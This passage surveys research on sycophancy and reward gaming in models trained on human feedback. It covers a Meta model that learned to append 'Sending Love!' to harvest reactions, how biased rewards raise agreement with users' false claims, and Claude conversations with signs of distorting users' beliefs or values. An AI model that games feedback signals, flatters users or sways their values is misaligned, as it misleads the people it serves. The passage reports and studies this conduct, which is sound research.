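*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at Meta partly to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users give to about one message in a thousand. In a live trial, the version trained most strongly for these reactions received 28% more of them. Users often leave them when ending a conversation warmly, and with too much optimisation the model began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety also fell. A version that put a third as much weight on Love reactions received 9.7% more of them and lost less helpfulness.

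Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how far a biased reward can move a model. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and the learned reward is 1 higher for agreeing than for correcting. Under the RLHF objective from the section on comparisons, with λ = 1, the trained model agrees 40% of the time. The same reward would raise a 1% rate of agreement to 2.7%, so the bias adds little agreement when the model rarely agreed to begin with. Subtracting 1 from the reward for agreeing would cancel the effect here, and Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that does so in general.

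However, biased preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. After training on example answers but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models learned from preference datasets, not from users' live reactions, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect where a model can influence its own ratings.

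Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also found only a weak preference for agreement in three datasets, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Placing a matching profile of the user before the question had a clearer effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The profile has this effect without any training on the user's feedback.

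Whether conversations change what people value is harder to measure. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that users might come to hold distorted beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In separate data from users who chose to give feedback, conversations with moderate or severe signs received more approval than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the assistant had written, and a thumbs-up given at the time would not record that regret.
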